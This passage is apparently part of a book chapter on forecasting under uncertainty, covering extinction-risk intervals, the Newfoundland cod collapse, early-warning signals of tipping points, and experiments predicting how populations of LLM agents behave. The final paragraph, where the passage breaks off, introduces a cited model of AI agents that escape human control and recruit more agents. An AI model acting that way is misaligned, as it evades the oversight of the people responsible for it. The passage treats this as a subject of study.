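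Ellner and Holmes map these combinations into regions of safety, danger and uncertainty. In one of their examples, biologists have 25 annual counts of a population that has a σ of 0.08 and has been shrinking by about 10% a year. At that rate, it would fall to a tenth of its present size in about 23 years. Under Ellner and Holmes's formula, the biologists can be confident that it will not fall that far within 10 years, and equally confident that it will within 50 years. The interval for the probability that it will do so within 23 years runs from about 3% to 97%. A longer forecast can therefore be more certain here, whereas forecasts of a chaotic system get worse the further ahead they are made.

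### Hakoyama's intervals

Hakoyama worked out the intervals without assuming that σ is known. The underlying model is the same random walk with a steady drift. If d is the logarithm of the present population divided by the extinction threshold, the probability of reaching the threshold within T years is

G = Φ( (−μT − d) / σ√T ) + e^(−2μd/σ²) Φ( (μT − d) / σ√T ).

The first term is the chance that the population is below the threshold at the end of the period. The second is the chance that it fell below the threshold earlier and then rose back above it. This still counts as extinction because a real population could not recover.

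Hakoyama rewrites the formula using two quantities:

w = (d + μT) / σ√T and z = (d − μT) / σ√T.

Of w and z, the more important is usually w, the number of standard deviations between the population's expected final size and the threshold. When z is large, G is close to Φ(−w). The method calculates separate intervals for w and z, then combines them into an interval for G.

Two invented populations show why the size of the risk matters so much. Both have shrunk by an average of 2% a year over a 25-year record, and they differ only in how much they vary from year to year. For each, a manager wants to know the chance of a 99% fall at some point in the next 50 years. The table uses the simple approximation in which σ is known.

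| | Steady population | Erratic population |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly random variation, σ | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Estimate of w | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| 95% interval for w | 2.3 to 7.9 | −1.1 to 4.5 |
| Estimated risk | 3 in 10 million | 8% |
| 95% interval for the risk | 0% to 1% | 0% to 90% |

The error in w is about 2.8 in either direction for both populations. For the steady population, even the worst value in that range leaves the threshold more than two standard deviations away. For the erratic one, the risk of a crash could be anywhere from near zero to near certain. A population in very rapid decline would have a large negative w, and the manager could be just as sure that it would crash.

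Hakoyama's method allows for error in σ, which raises the top of the first interval to about 4% and the top of the second to about 91%. Hakoyama simulated 2,688 combinations of population and record, and the new intervals missed the true risk 5.3% of the time on average, close to the intended 5%. Intervals that treat σ as known missed it 27% of the time.

Hakoyama also calculated how long a record has to be to show that the risk is below 10%. If the true risk is tiny, a record 10–20% as long as the forecast is enough, so 10 to 20 years of data can support a 100-year forecast. Fieberg and Ellner's ratio was the reverse, with the forecast 10–20% as long as the record. The required record gets longer as the true risk approaches 10%.

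### The Japanese eel

The IUCN lists the Japanese eel as Endangered because its numbers have fallen so much. Hakoyama applied the method to two series of Japanese catches from 1957 to 2020, one of young "glass" eels and one of older inland eels. For the inland series, the estimated chance of extinction within 100 years was 4 in 100 million, with an interval reaching 0.4%. For glass eels, it was 3 × 10⁻²². Both estimates are far below the 10% needed for even the Vulnerable category. In *Can extinction risk be reliably estimated even with limited data?*, Hakoyama argues that listing large populations by percentage decline overstates their danger of extinction and can divert effort from species that need it more.

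The figures are low because Hakoyama set the extinction threshold at a single eel, while the inland catch corresponds to about 300,000 eels. The catch has been shrinking by about 6% a year, and a century of that would leave roughly 800 eels. The population could therefore fall by 99.7% without counting as extinct. The estimate may be useful for comparing extinction risk across species, but a ministry that wants to keep an eel fishery going should worry about the decline itself.

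Hakoyama tested how well the method works when its assumptions fail. Simulated counting errors, runs of good and bad years, and a weak effect of crowding on growth all distorted the estimates somewhat, but never enough to change the classification. The tests did not cover rare catastrophes, abrupt changes in conditions or seriously misleading catch reports, and Hakoyama says these need separate checks.

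A catastrophe missing from the record could easily matter more than anything in the formula. Suppose each year has a one in a thousand chance of a disease that would wipe out the species. The chance of extinction within a century is then at least 9.5%, just below the Vulnerable threshold. A 64-year record would contain no such outbreak 94% of the time. The eel's classification is therefore much less certain than a figure like 3 × 10⁻²² suggests, because it depends on a judgement about disasters that cannot be made from catch data.

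Another weakness is the reliance on catches, which depend on fishing effort as well as the number of fish. Hakoyama found that trends in effort would not change the result. A similar problem contributed to the collapse of a major Canadian fishery.

### Northern cod

Canada took control of most of the cod grounds off Newfoundland and Labrador in 1977. Its fisheries department set quotas intended to take about a fifth of the stock each year, so it needed to estimate how many fish there were. Its scientists relied mainly on surveys by research ships, which sampled the whole area to a fixed design every autumn, and on the catch per hour reported by commercial trawlers.

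In the 1980s, the trawlers' catch rates suggested a much healthier stock than the surveys did. Cod gather in dense schools even when they are scarce, and crews were getting better at finding them, so catch rates stayed high while the stock shrank. The assessments gave these rates considerable weight. Because a quota is a fixed tonnage, overestimating the stock led directly to overfishing. If the department thought there were twice as many fish as there were, a quota meant to take 20% of them would take 40%.

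In 1989, the scientists cut their estimate sharply and advised that keeping to the target would mean a quota of about 125,000 tonnes. The government feared for jobs and set the quota at 235,000. In July 1992, the government closed the fishery, which put some 30,000 people out of work. The closure was meant to last two years, but the government did not declare it over until 2024. Trust in a bad assessment explains the overfishing before 1989, but after that the politicians had a better assessment and did not follow it.

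Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters published *Uncertainty, Resource Exploitation, and Conservation* in 1993, less than a year after the closure. They argued that this pattern is normal wherever people exploit a natural resource. Natural fluctuations hide overexploitation until it is severe, and without controlled experiments scientists rarely agree in time. The industry also has the money and influence to resist cuts. They advised managers to act before scientists reach a consensus, to prefer reversible measures that work under several hypotheses, and to keep monitoring the results.

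The cod assessors could have applied some of this advice without a better model. Their two indicators implied different quotas for years, and a rule to use the lower quota until the indicators agreed would have reduced the catch earlier. This is easier to see in hindsight, and the rule would have cost the industry a lot of money if the trawlers' figures had been right.

### Measuring a forecast horizon

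Where forecasts can be checked against outcomes often enough, researchers can measure the forecast horizon instead of calculating it from a formula. In *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants*, Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues (2015) define the horizon as the point where a forecast's quality falls below a minimum, so researchers have to choose both the measure of quality and the minimum. In one demonstration, they simulated a chaotic population and required a correlation of at least 0.5 between the forecast and the truth, a figure they call arbitrary. The correlation fell to almost zero within 30 generations, and it fell sooner if the growth rate used in the forecast was slightly wrong.

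Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues (2024), in *The Ecological Forecast Horizon Revisited*, distinguish three horizons:

- **The potential horizon** is the time until slightly different runs of the same model diverge. It is an upper limit, because it ignores the model's own errors.
- **The actual horizon** is the time until the model's error, measured against real observations, exceeds a stated tolerance.
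- **The relative horizon** is the time until the model stops beating a baseline, such as the long-term average or the assumption that nothing will change.

For the relative horizon, they calculate

skill = 1 − (model's average error / baseline's average error).

If the model is wrong by 1.2 degrees on average and the baseline by 1.5, the skill is 0.2. The horizon ends when the skill reaches zero.

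A study of soil temperature at 13 stations in France measured both the size of a forecast's error and how long the forecast beat a baseline, which is its relative horizon. The forecast came from a machine-learning model that started from the latest measurements, and the baseline was a physical model that did not. Near the surface, the machine-learning model typically beat the baseline for 12 hours, but both models were off by more than 1.5 degrees after six. A farmer who needed that accuracy would have gained nothing from the last six hours of the advantage. In the deepest layer, the advantage lasted four days, but both models typically stayed within 1.5 degrees for the whole two-week test, so the farmer could have kept using either one long after the relative horizon had passed. The test used a single starting date in February 2022, so the figures could differ in another season.

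Measured horizons range from hours to decades:

| Forecast | What counted as useful | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Surface soil temperature | Beats the baseline | 12 hours |
| Soil temperature in the deepest layer | Beats the baseline | 4 days |
| Plankton numbers in a laboratory community | Predictable despite chaos | 15 to 30 days |
| Peak of an influenza outbreak | Correct timing | Up to 7 weeks |
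| Height of Norway spruce near Freiburg | Right class of timber yield | About three decades |

Petchey and colleagues cite the plankton and influenza results from earlier studies. For the trees, Wesselkamp and colleagues took their tolerance from the tables foresters use to estimate timber yields, and counted a forecast as wrong once it put a stand in a neighbouring class. By this standard, the average forecast for Douglas fir was wrong from the start. When they widened the tolerance to two classes, the forecast horizon for three of the five species extended to the end of the simulation. They treat the forest case as a demonstration because they had to reconstruct most of the observations from the yield tables.

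### Comparing the interval with the threshold

As with the trading cap, an extinction forecast's usefulness for a decision depends on whether its interval includes the threshold for acting. Critics of these forecasts instead judged an interval by how much of the range from 0 to 100% it covered. An IUCN assessor can list a species as Vulnerable based on an interval of 15% to 95%, because all of it lies above the 10% threshold, but an interval of 7% to 13% doesn't settle whether the species qualifies, even though it is far more precise.

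If 10% were the threshold for acting on the two invented populations, the manager could already leave the steady one alone. The erratic one's estimated risk is 8%, but showing that its true risk is below 10% would take about 8,000 years of counts, even if σ were known. The manager would have to decide about that population on other grounds, such as what a rescue would cost and whether it could wait.

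An ordinary confidence interval covers only errors in the model's parameters, so the assessor should widen it to include other plausible models before making the comparison. For the eel, that means adding a range of catastrophe rates. For cod, it would have meant calculating a quota from each indicator separately and checking whether the planned quota was safe under both.

Managers choose between measures more often than they classify species. A model can rank the measures correctly even when it estimates the risk poorly, because many of the same errors affect every option. McCarthy (2003) found that population viability analysis identified the best management option 67–74% of the time with 10 years of data, and 92–93% of the time with 100 years. The 26–33% error rate with 10 years of data may be acceptable for a measure that the manager can reverse next season, but it is too high for one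 that is hard to undo, such as flooding a valley.

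## Whether warning signals before collapse can be trusted

Ecologists and climate scientists have proposed warning signals that might help managers notice an approaching collapse they cannot forecast. The signals depend only on how a system fluctuates, so a manager needs a good record of measurements but no model of the system. They concern tipping points, thresholds past which a small change moves a system into a different, lasting state. For example, a clear lake may turn murky as nutrients build up and stay murky even after the pollution falls.

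### Critical slowing down

Near some kinds of tipping point, a system recovers more slowly from small shocks. This effect, known as critical slowing down, comes from the physics of magnets, according to Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, describe it with an equation in one variable. If y is the system's distance from its normal state, then

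dy = −αy dt + σ dW.

The first term pulls the system back at a rate α, and the second adds random shocks of typical size σ. As the tipping point approaches, α falls toward zero. Each disturbance then lasts longer, so successive measurements resemble each other more. Their correlation, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, is e^(−αΔ), where Δ is the time between measurements. New shocks also arrive before the old ones have faded, so the variance, σ²/2α, grows.

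Suppose a shock moves a marketplace price $10 away from its usual level, and the operator records the price once a day.

| Recovery rate α, per day | Left of the $10 after three days | Autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | 0.37 | baseline |
| 0.5 | $2.23 | 0.61 | 2 times baseline |
| 0.1 | $7.41 | 0.90 | 10 times baseline |

In 2009, the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues proposed monitoring variance and autocorrelation to see whether a transition was coming (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2024, *Learning from the past*). Researchers usually look for a steady rise in either statistic.

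Analysts can also use the trend to estimate when the system will reach its tipping point. For the type of tipping point that ecologists most often assume, α² falls in a straight line if conditions worsen steadily. If it has fallen from 1 to 0.5 in five months, it should reach zero in another five. Du Plessis and colleagues warn that this extrapolation fails if conditions stop worsening, if another part of the system becomes the slowest to recover, or if the tipping point is still too far away for the straight line to hold.

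### Tests in laboratories, lakes and hives

Laboratory experiments give the cleanest tests because researchers can repeat them and keep some populations in steady conditions for comparison. The signals appear in these experiments, though not always in the expected form. When clumps of chick-heart cells are about to switch to an alternating beat, variance rises but autocorrelation falls. Ma and colleagues explain that the direction of change depends on the kind of transition, so someone watching only for a rise in autocorrelation would miss this transition.

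*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a whole lake dominated by small plankton-eating fish. The researchers added 42 adult largemouth bass to the 39 already there, in three batches over two summers. The bass bred and began hunting the small fish, which changed the numbers of plankton and algae. For three summers, the team measured chlorophyll, a guide to the amount of algae, every few minutes in both this lake and a nearby lake that they left alone.

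In the altered lake, variance was high for most of 2009 and early 2010, and autocorrelation came close to 1 for weeks at a time. The two lakes had similar food webs by about August 2010, so the signals came more than a year before the change was complete. However, the change was already under way when they appeared, and the experiment did not test whether anyone could still have reversed it. Carpenter and colleagues describe their conditions as ideal, with slow change, frequent measurements and a second lake for comparison. Carpenter acknowledged in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* that such intensive monitoring may not be practical everywhere. The experiment also cannot provide a false-alarm rate, because it had only one altered lake and one comparison lake.

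Ordinary monitoring has given much weaker results. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested a wide range of indicators on plankton records from nine lakes, 44 that led up to a tipping point and 242 that did not. Most indicators did no better than chance. The best group of methods, which combined records of several kinds of plankton, was right about 59% of the time with monthly data and 71% with yearly data, and both figures were very uncertain. These are best-case results, because O'Brien and colleagues prepared the data in whichever way worked best on the lakes that tipped.

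*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) studied ten beehives in northern Italy. Five had a mite infestation and eventually collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. Each indicator's score was the chance that it would rank a collapsing hive as more at risk than a surviving one, so guessing would score 0.5. With daily temperatures, variance scored 0.32 and autocorrelation 0.48. A simple fall in average temperature did better, scoring 0.57 with daily data and 0.66 with readings every 20 minutes.

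A beekeeper could not have used even the best indicator to decide which hives to treat. At the threshold that best separated the two groups, the daily data eventually triggered an alarm for three of the five collapsing hives and all five healthy ones. Ten hives are too few to estimate the error rate precisely.

### Why past collapses flatter the signals

Records of the distant past let researchers test warning signals on more collapses than they could stage. In *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down*, Lenton, Livina and colleagues (2012) re-examined three climate records from the end of the last ice age and found robust slowing before one abrupt warming. Ma and colleagues examined 12 transitions, including losses of oxygen in the Mediterranean, the ends of ice ages and upheavals in Pueblo societies of the American Southwest. Variance rose before nine of them and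 autocorrelation before seven. A fair coin tossed 12 times would land heads at least nine times about 7% of the time, so even the variance result is only modest evidence.

*How one might miss early warning signals of critical transitions*, a study of two currency pairs, also surveyed papers published from 2014 to 2017 on many kinds of system. Most of the papers had found significant signals before extreme events, and only a few reported failures. This count cannot be used to calculate a false-alarm rate, because it leaves out quiet periods, when the same signals may also have appeared.

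A high share of collapses can follow a warning signal even if very few signals lead to a collapse. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, compare this problem to a 1968 California criminal case. An expert witness had testified that a random person had less than a one in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction because, among millions of people, more than one might match.

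To measure the bias, Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population in constant conditions, so nothing was pushing it toward a tipping point. By chance, it occasionally fell below the size from which it could recover. They selected 266 runs that ended this way and found that rising variance and autocorrelation were more common just before collapse than in the simulations as a whole. To collapse by chance, a population has to move in the same direction several times in quick succession, which raises both statistics. A researcher who studied only the collapsed populations would mistake these increases for signs of a gradual loss of stability.

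Boettiger and Hastings argue that the populations' later collapse doesn't prove the warnings right, because each population was still more likely to recover than collapse when the warning came. In a follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), they found that any unusually large swing can produce the same pattern, even if the population then returns to normal. Replicated experiments avoid the bias because researchers keep the populations that didn't collapse in the sample.

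### Missing and misleading signals

Critical slowing down depends on conditions that many systems don't meet. Du Plessis and colleagues list four: a slow approach to a suitable kind of tipping point, small and simple random shocks, plentiful data, and a consistent trend close to the threshold. A sudden shock or a rapid change in conditions can cause a collapse without any slowing beforehand. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe models in which recovery speeds up before a transition. In the lakes that O'Brien and colleagues studied, only four of the 18 plankton communities had changed in a way that fitted a tipping point, although others had also changed abruptly.

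*Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) notes that the signals can also appear when no tipping point is near. In the one-variable equation, doubling the size of the random shocks quadruples the variance even though α stays the same. If each shock tends to resemble the last, as the shocks to the hive temperatures did, autocorrelation is high from the start.

Even a real signal may take too long to detect. When Proverbio and colleagues simulated a bee colony approaching collapse, one year of data never gave a lasting, statistically significant signal, however often they sampled it. They needed about 1,600 days of data, but an infested colony can collapse within one or two years. In systems with several interacting variables, the usual signals may emerge only very close to the threshold, according to *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026). If one system's collapse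 sets off another's, there may be a warning before the first collapse but not the second, as in some of the simulations in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025).

A published warning, like a forecast, can change the outcome, because owners might withdraw their agents at once and cause the collapse. People's behaviour can also hide a signal. *Modelling coupled human–environment complexity for the future of the biosphere* reports that adding human behaviour to environmental models can mute the usual signals, though data on the people often give better warnings than data on the environment. On the marketplace, staff who smoothed out every small price swing would keep price variance low even if the market were becoming more fragile. The operator might learn more from how often the staff had to step in.

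### Detectors trained on simulated collapses

Machine-learning researchers have looked for subtler patterns by training classifiers on many simulated systems, some of which tip. Early results were promising. *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning* (Bury, Dylewsky and colleagues, 2023) described a classifier that outperformed the common signals on simulations and on chick-heart cells. *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions* (Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues, 2022) reported that a network called EWSNet could reliably predict real transitions in climate and in animal populations.

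EWSNet did badly on the nine lakes in a study that three of its developers co-wrote. With monthly data, one version detected 92% of the tipping points but gave false alarms for 80% of the other records. A version trained on rescaled data detected 12% and gave false alarms for 23%, so it was more likely to raise an alarm when no tipping point was coming than when one was. O'Brien and colleagues had not tuned the network to each lake, although its developers recommend doing so. They point out that tuning may require a model of the lake, and the detector may then add little to that model.

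More recent detectors have similar trouble outside their training data. *Neural models for prediction of spatially patterned phase transitions* (Dylewsky, Kéfi and colleagues, 2025) studied dryland vegetation and found that swapping the sources of training and test data often changed performance dramatically. *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* (Zhuge, Li and Chen, 2025) trained a detector to predict where tipping would occur. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) later tested that detector on a task it wasn't built for, and it scored 0.44 across 12 simulated systems, slightly worse than guessing.

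Sevinchan and colleagues' own detector, TipPFN, can also use examples, which are records of other episodes in the same system. They scored it on three sets of real data, again with 0.5 for guessing:

| Data | TipPFN, no examples | TipPFN, two examples | Rising variance | A detector from 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epileptic seizures | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Water-flea extinctions | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
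| A noisy laboratory system | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.48 |

Two examples greatly improved the scores for seizures and water fleas, but a single example lowered the seizure score to 0.36. Every method's scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the settings that gave each method its best average across all the test systems.

A new marketplace has no earlier collapses to learn from, whereas a hospital can collect examples from a patient's earlier seizures. This also limits Ma and colleagues' classifier, which beat variance and autocorrelation on most of their records but learns from a system's past transitions. For the water fleas, simulated examples worked even better than real ones. The marketplace operator could also use simulated collapses, but would then be relying on the simulation again.

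### What an alarm can justify

Suppose the marketplace collapses in 2% of years, and a detector catches 80% of collapses and gives a false alarm in 10% of other years. Over 1,000 years, the detector would catch 16 of the 20 collapses and give 98 false alarms in the other 980 years. Only 16 of its 114 alarms, or about one in seven, would be correct.

This imaginary detector is far better than those tested on the lakes. The table shows what an alarm would mean if the lake detectors' error rates applied to a year of trading. The "best all-round indicator" is the one that did best across O'Brien and colleagues' tests.

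| Detector | Collapses caught | False alarms | Chance of collapse after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary detector | 80% | 10% | 14% |
| EWSNet, first version | 92% | 80% | 2.3% |
| EWSNet, rescaled version | 12% | 23% | 1.1% |
| Best all-round indicator, monthly data | 62% | 51% | 2.4% |
| Best all-round indicator, yearly data | 70% | 48% | 2.9% |

A 14% chance that an alarm is correct can still justify action. Using the earlier payoffs, uncapped trading would lose $400,000 on average in a year with an alarm. The trading cap would earn $260,000 and the automatic halt $410,000, while closing the market to agents for the year would earn nothing, so the operator should switch on the halt. The halt would cost $200,000 if the alarm was false and save $7 million if it was correct, so it breaks even when the chance of a correct alarm is about 2.8%. Of the lake detectors, only the last gives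 a chance above that, and only barely.

With the imaginary detector, a precaution is worth taking after an alarm if using it needlessly costs less than about a sixth of what it saves when a collapse comes. Du Plessis and colleagues point out that a precaution that costs nothing needs no warning system, because the manager should always take it. An alarm is most useful for precautions that are too expensive to leave on all the time but cheap to switch on and off.

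The alarm is even less reliable if some collapses give no signal. If sudden shocks cause half of all collapses, the detector catches only 40% of them all, and about one alarm in 13 is correct. The halt would still be worthwhile, but the cap would be only slightly better than uncapped trading.

A costly change of regime, such as closing the market to agents, needs more evidence than one alarm. If a second detector with the same error rates but independent errors also gave an alarm, the chance of a collapse would rise from 14% to 57%, and closing the market for the year would be the best of the four options. Two statistics calculated from the same prices would not have independent errors, because one unusual run of prices can raise both. Evidence of a different kind would help more, such as a comparison market that stayed calm or a known reason why the agents were becoming less stable.

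The alarm must also come early enough for the response. TipPFN detected instability in one power grid two minutes before the failure became apparent, which is enough time for an automatic switch to act but too little for people to meet and decide. Slower measures must already be in place, and a long period without a warning is a poor reason to remove them. *Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions?* models a manager who receives a warning once an indicator passes a set value. The manager may take more risks while there is no warning, which makes crossing the tipping point more likely.

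## Experiments on populations of AI agents

Anyone can put the same question to an AI agent thousands of times and count the answers, whereas a manager can't make the same lake collapse twice. A marketplace operator could therefore measure how a single agent responds in each situation it might meet, calculate what a whole population of such agents would do, and check the calculation against a simulated market. If the two agree, the operator can replace some tests of whole markets with less expensive tests of single agents.

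### Sharing a post on a network

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) reports a clean test of this idea in simulated social networks of 1,000 agents, all running Mistral 7B, a small language model that anyone can download. The agents decided only whether to share a political post. Two of the four posts called for less migration, one concerned defunding the police, and one supported gun ownership.

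At the start of each run, a few randomly chosen agents had already shared the post. Whenever more of an agent's contacts shared it, the agent learned the new count and answered yes or no to sharing it. The run ended when no more agents shared it. Baumann and Starnini repeated this 100 times for nearly every combination of post, type of network and proportion of agents who had shared the post at the start.

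They also questioned single agents outside any network. They told an agent that m of its k contacts supported a post, asked it 200 times whether it would share the post, and recorded how often it said yes. They repeated this for every m at 147 values of k, up to 155 contacts, which took about two million queries per post.

The answers depended on the number of contacts as well as the fraction that had shared. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post did so at most 1% of the time. An agent that saw 20 of its 100 contacts share did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Agents with more contacts needed a smaller fraction of them to share before they became more likely than not to join in:

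| Agent's contacts | Fraction that had to share first |
|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% |
| 50 | 18–29% |
| 152 | 8–12% |

The content of a post affected sharing most among agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it 82% of the time if it was the gun post and at most 23% of the time if it was any of the others.

An agent gets a new chance to share each time another contact does. If f(m) is its chance of saying yes when m contacts have shared, the chance that it has shared by that point is

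F(m) = 1 − (1 − f(1)) × (1 − f(2)) × … × (1 − f(m)).

For example, if the chances are 10%, 20% and 50% for one, two and three sharing contacts, then F(3) is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 64%. Baumann and Starnini put these values into an existing mean-field theory of how behaviour spreads on networks, without adjusting anything to fit the simulated populations.

The predictions closely matched the simulations on all three types of network, including the starting share at which a post went from limited spread to reaching at least half the agents. They were least accurate for the police post, which spread somewhat earlier than predicted.

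Predictions were inaccurate when they ignored how many contacts each agent had. Baumann and Starnini averaged the measured responses across the numbers of contacts found in a network. In a network where a few agents had very many contacts, the predicted reach of a post was wrong by 17 to 38 percentage points on average. Agents with ten or more contacts made up only 11% of that network but received 94% of the weight in the average. They were also the easiest to persuade, so the average made every post look too contagious. On a sparse network, the average made the gun post look less contagious than it was, and the prediction missed a cascade that reached most of the agents. No correction based on the network alone could fix both errors.

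The successful predictions are not very impressive, because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, so the measured responses described them completely. Baumann and Starnini themselves say the agreement should be expected. The experiments also used only one model, one prompt and a yes-or-no choice. The failure is more informative, because a tester could easily make the same mistake by measuring trading agents in one typical setting, such as watching ten rivals, when the agents may behave quite differently watching a thousand.

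### Forecasting a whole discussion

Agents that exchange written arguments are harder to describe with two numbers. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) studied 9,600 groups of 32 agents. Each group discussed a maths problem or a political statement for eight rounds. Each agent had its own persona or expertise and received messages from "friendly" and "unfriendly" contacts. All the agents in a group ran on the same language model, which was one of four.

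El and colleagues borrowed a model from statistical mechanics, the physics of large numbers of interacting particles. An agent's chance of holding one of the two possible opinions in the next round is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−h)), with h = g + aF + bU.

Here g is the agent's own leaning on the question, F is the sum of its friendly contacts' current opinions (each +1 or −1), and U is the same sum for unfriendly contacts. The researchers estimated a, b and the leanings from recorded discussions, so this model, unlike Baumann and Starnini's, was fitted to groups. They then tested it on held-out questions and networks.

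The fitted model predicted an agent's next opinion with 75–86% accuracy. This score gives equal weight to agents that changed opinion and agents that didn't, and guessing would score 50%. When the model forecast all eight rounds from the opening opinions, its accuracy fell to 61–77%. Assuming that no agent would change opinion scored 53–65% on that task, so much of the model's advantage disappeared over a few rounds.

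It did better at forecasting how often each kind of outcome would occur, such as a split group reaching a clear majority. Its predicted frequencies were typically within three to five percentage points of the actual ones, although one was off by about ten. El and colleagues judged it on these frequencies because repeat runs of an identical group often ended differently, which limits how well anyone can forecast a particular group.

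The marketplace operator also needs to forecast a frequency, but its decision has a break-even point of 6.7%, so an error of three to five percentage points would be too large unless the forecast was close to zero or well above 10%.

### Better on individuals, worse on the group

A model that predicts individual agents better can still fail to predict the group better. Itkin (2026) tested this in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, using El and colleagues' published data and simpler models with different amounts of information. The results for Llama agents discussing political statements are a stark example. Lower numbers are better in both columns, and the group's average opinion runs from −1 to +1.

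| What the model knew | Error on individual agents | Error on the group's average |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's own opinions | 0.224 | 0.171 |
| Also the group's average opinion | 0.183 | 0.421 |
| Also the opinions of each agent's contacts | 0.145 | 0.531 |

The model that predicted individual agents' opinions least accurately was the most accurate at forecasting the group. To predict one agent's next opinion, a model starts from the real opinions in the current round, but to forecast the group, it has to start each round from its own earlier predictions. A slight lean toward agreement then makes the simulated contacts agree more, which pushes the next round further the same way.

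Itkin chose this case because the reversal was so clear, and it isn't typical. Information about contacts improved the individual predictions in all 16 combinations of language model, question type and test. It improved the estimated group forecast in 14, but the improvement was statistically clear in only six. These figures aren't evidence against El and colleagues' own model, which also used information about the personas and questions.

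A later experiment shows why it matters whether a prediction is made before or after the data are collected. Itkin had found that adding agents' past opinions made group forecasts worse for the language model Gemma and better for Qwen. Itkin then fixed the forecasting models and comparisons before collecting 192 new discussions of 24 new statements. The new data confirmed neither effect for forecasts made from the opening opinions.

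Past opinions did help with Qwen once the forecaster had seen the first three of six rounds. Even then, a network model adjusted to those three rounds had more than ten times the squared error of a model that used only two numbers: how often agents that agreed with the statement continued to agree, and how often agents that disagreed switched. An operator should therefore test any elaborate market model against one this simple, comparing their forecasts for the whole market.

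### Memory and the size of the group

In the experiments on conventions, the agents do have a short memory. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), pairs of agents repeatedly chose between two words. Both gained points if they chose the same word and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last few encounters, and nobody told the agents to agree as a population.

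An agent's first choice was a poor predictor of the word its population would settle on. Agents running four different language models had almost the same initial preference between "her" and "his". In populations of 24, agents running Qwen or Phi settled on "her", while agents running GPT-4o or Llama settled on "his". With other pairs of words, populations sometimes settled on the word that single agents had initially favoured less.

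A fuller measurement of the same agents worked much better. Flint and colleagues recorded the model's probability of choosing each word for every possible memory, then used these probabilities to simulate populations. The simulations closely matched populations of live agents. As in the experiment on sharing posts, single-agent tests succeeded when they covered every situation an agent could meet.

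The number of situations grows very quickly with memory. With two words, a remembered encounter can go four ways, so a memory of five encounters has 4⁵, or 1,024, possible contents. With ten words, each encounter can go 100 ways, and a memory of five encounters has ten billion possible contents. A trading agent that remembers a month of prices and messages has far too many possible memories to test them all, so a tester would have to assume that similar memories lead to similar behaviour.

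Larger populations, however, were easier to predict. For one pair of words, the favoured word won 63% of runs in small GPT-4o populations and every run in the largest. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the language model and the words. Random early choices, which can decide the outcome in a small group, average out in a large one.

If a test uses the wrong network, a larger population can make the tester more confident of the wrong answer. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) used the stored responses in networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. In 40 of the 42 combinations of language model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word usually won on every network. One exception was GPT-4o's choice between "she" and "he". When any agent could meet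 any other, "she" won 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and all runs with more. When each agent had only four fixed contacts, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and all of them with 100,000.

Passaro and colleagues did not query any live agents, so their results are predictions that still need a direct test. The stored responses also came from agents whose partners were strangers. Agents that knew they were dealing with the same four partners might respond differently.

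How agents respond to a majority can also change with the size of the group. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how strongly agents followed the majority in groups of 20 to 500, using three language models. The same type of curve fitted every group size, but its parameters changed. As groups grew, the pull of the majority stayed level or increased slightly, while the agents' own bias tended to shrink. Baumann and Starnini cite another study in which the pull of the majority weakened as groups grew. Someone who measures agents in a group of 20 therefore can't safely assume whether that pull will be stronger or weaker in a group of 500.

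### Thresholds that a small test can miss

Stability can also depend on which alternatives the agents have. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) calculates what share of a population must be stubborn agents, which never change their choice, to move the population from one convention to another. The calculation uses measured responses from four language models and a mean-field theory, which the researchers checked against simulations. For one pair of conventions in a DeepSeek population, a 3% share of stubborn agents was enough in one direction, but the reverse change needed more than 63%.

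A convention that withstands a direct challenge may still be replaced in two stages, through a third convention. Fewer than 10% of routes through a single intermediate convention reduced the total number of stubborn agents needed, so a tester who checked only direct changes would usually get the right answer but could badly overestimate the stability of a few conventions. Merely making a third option available also changed the thresholds, so an operator that added a new type of contract to its market would have to repeat the test.

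Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, consider a more alarming threshold. Their theory concerns agents that have escaped human control and try to add more agents to their group. If N is the number of agents and τ the length of one attempt, the group changes at the rate

dN/dt = (N/τ) × (κp(N) − μ),

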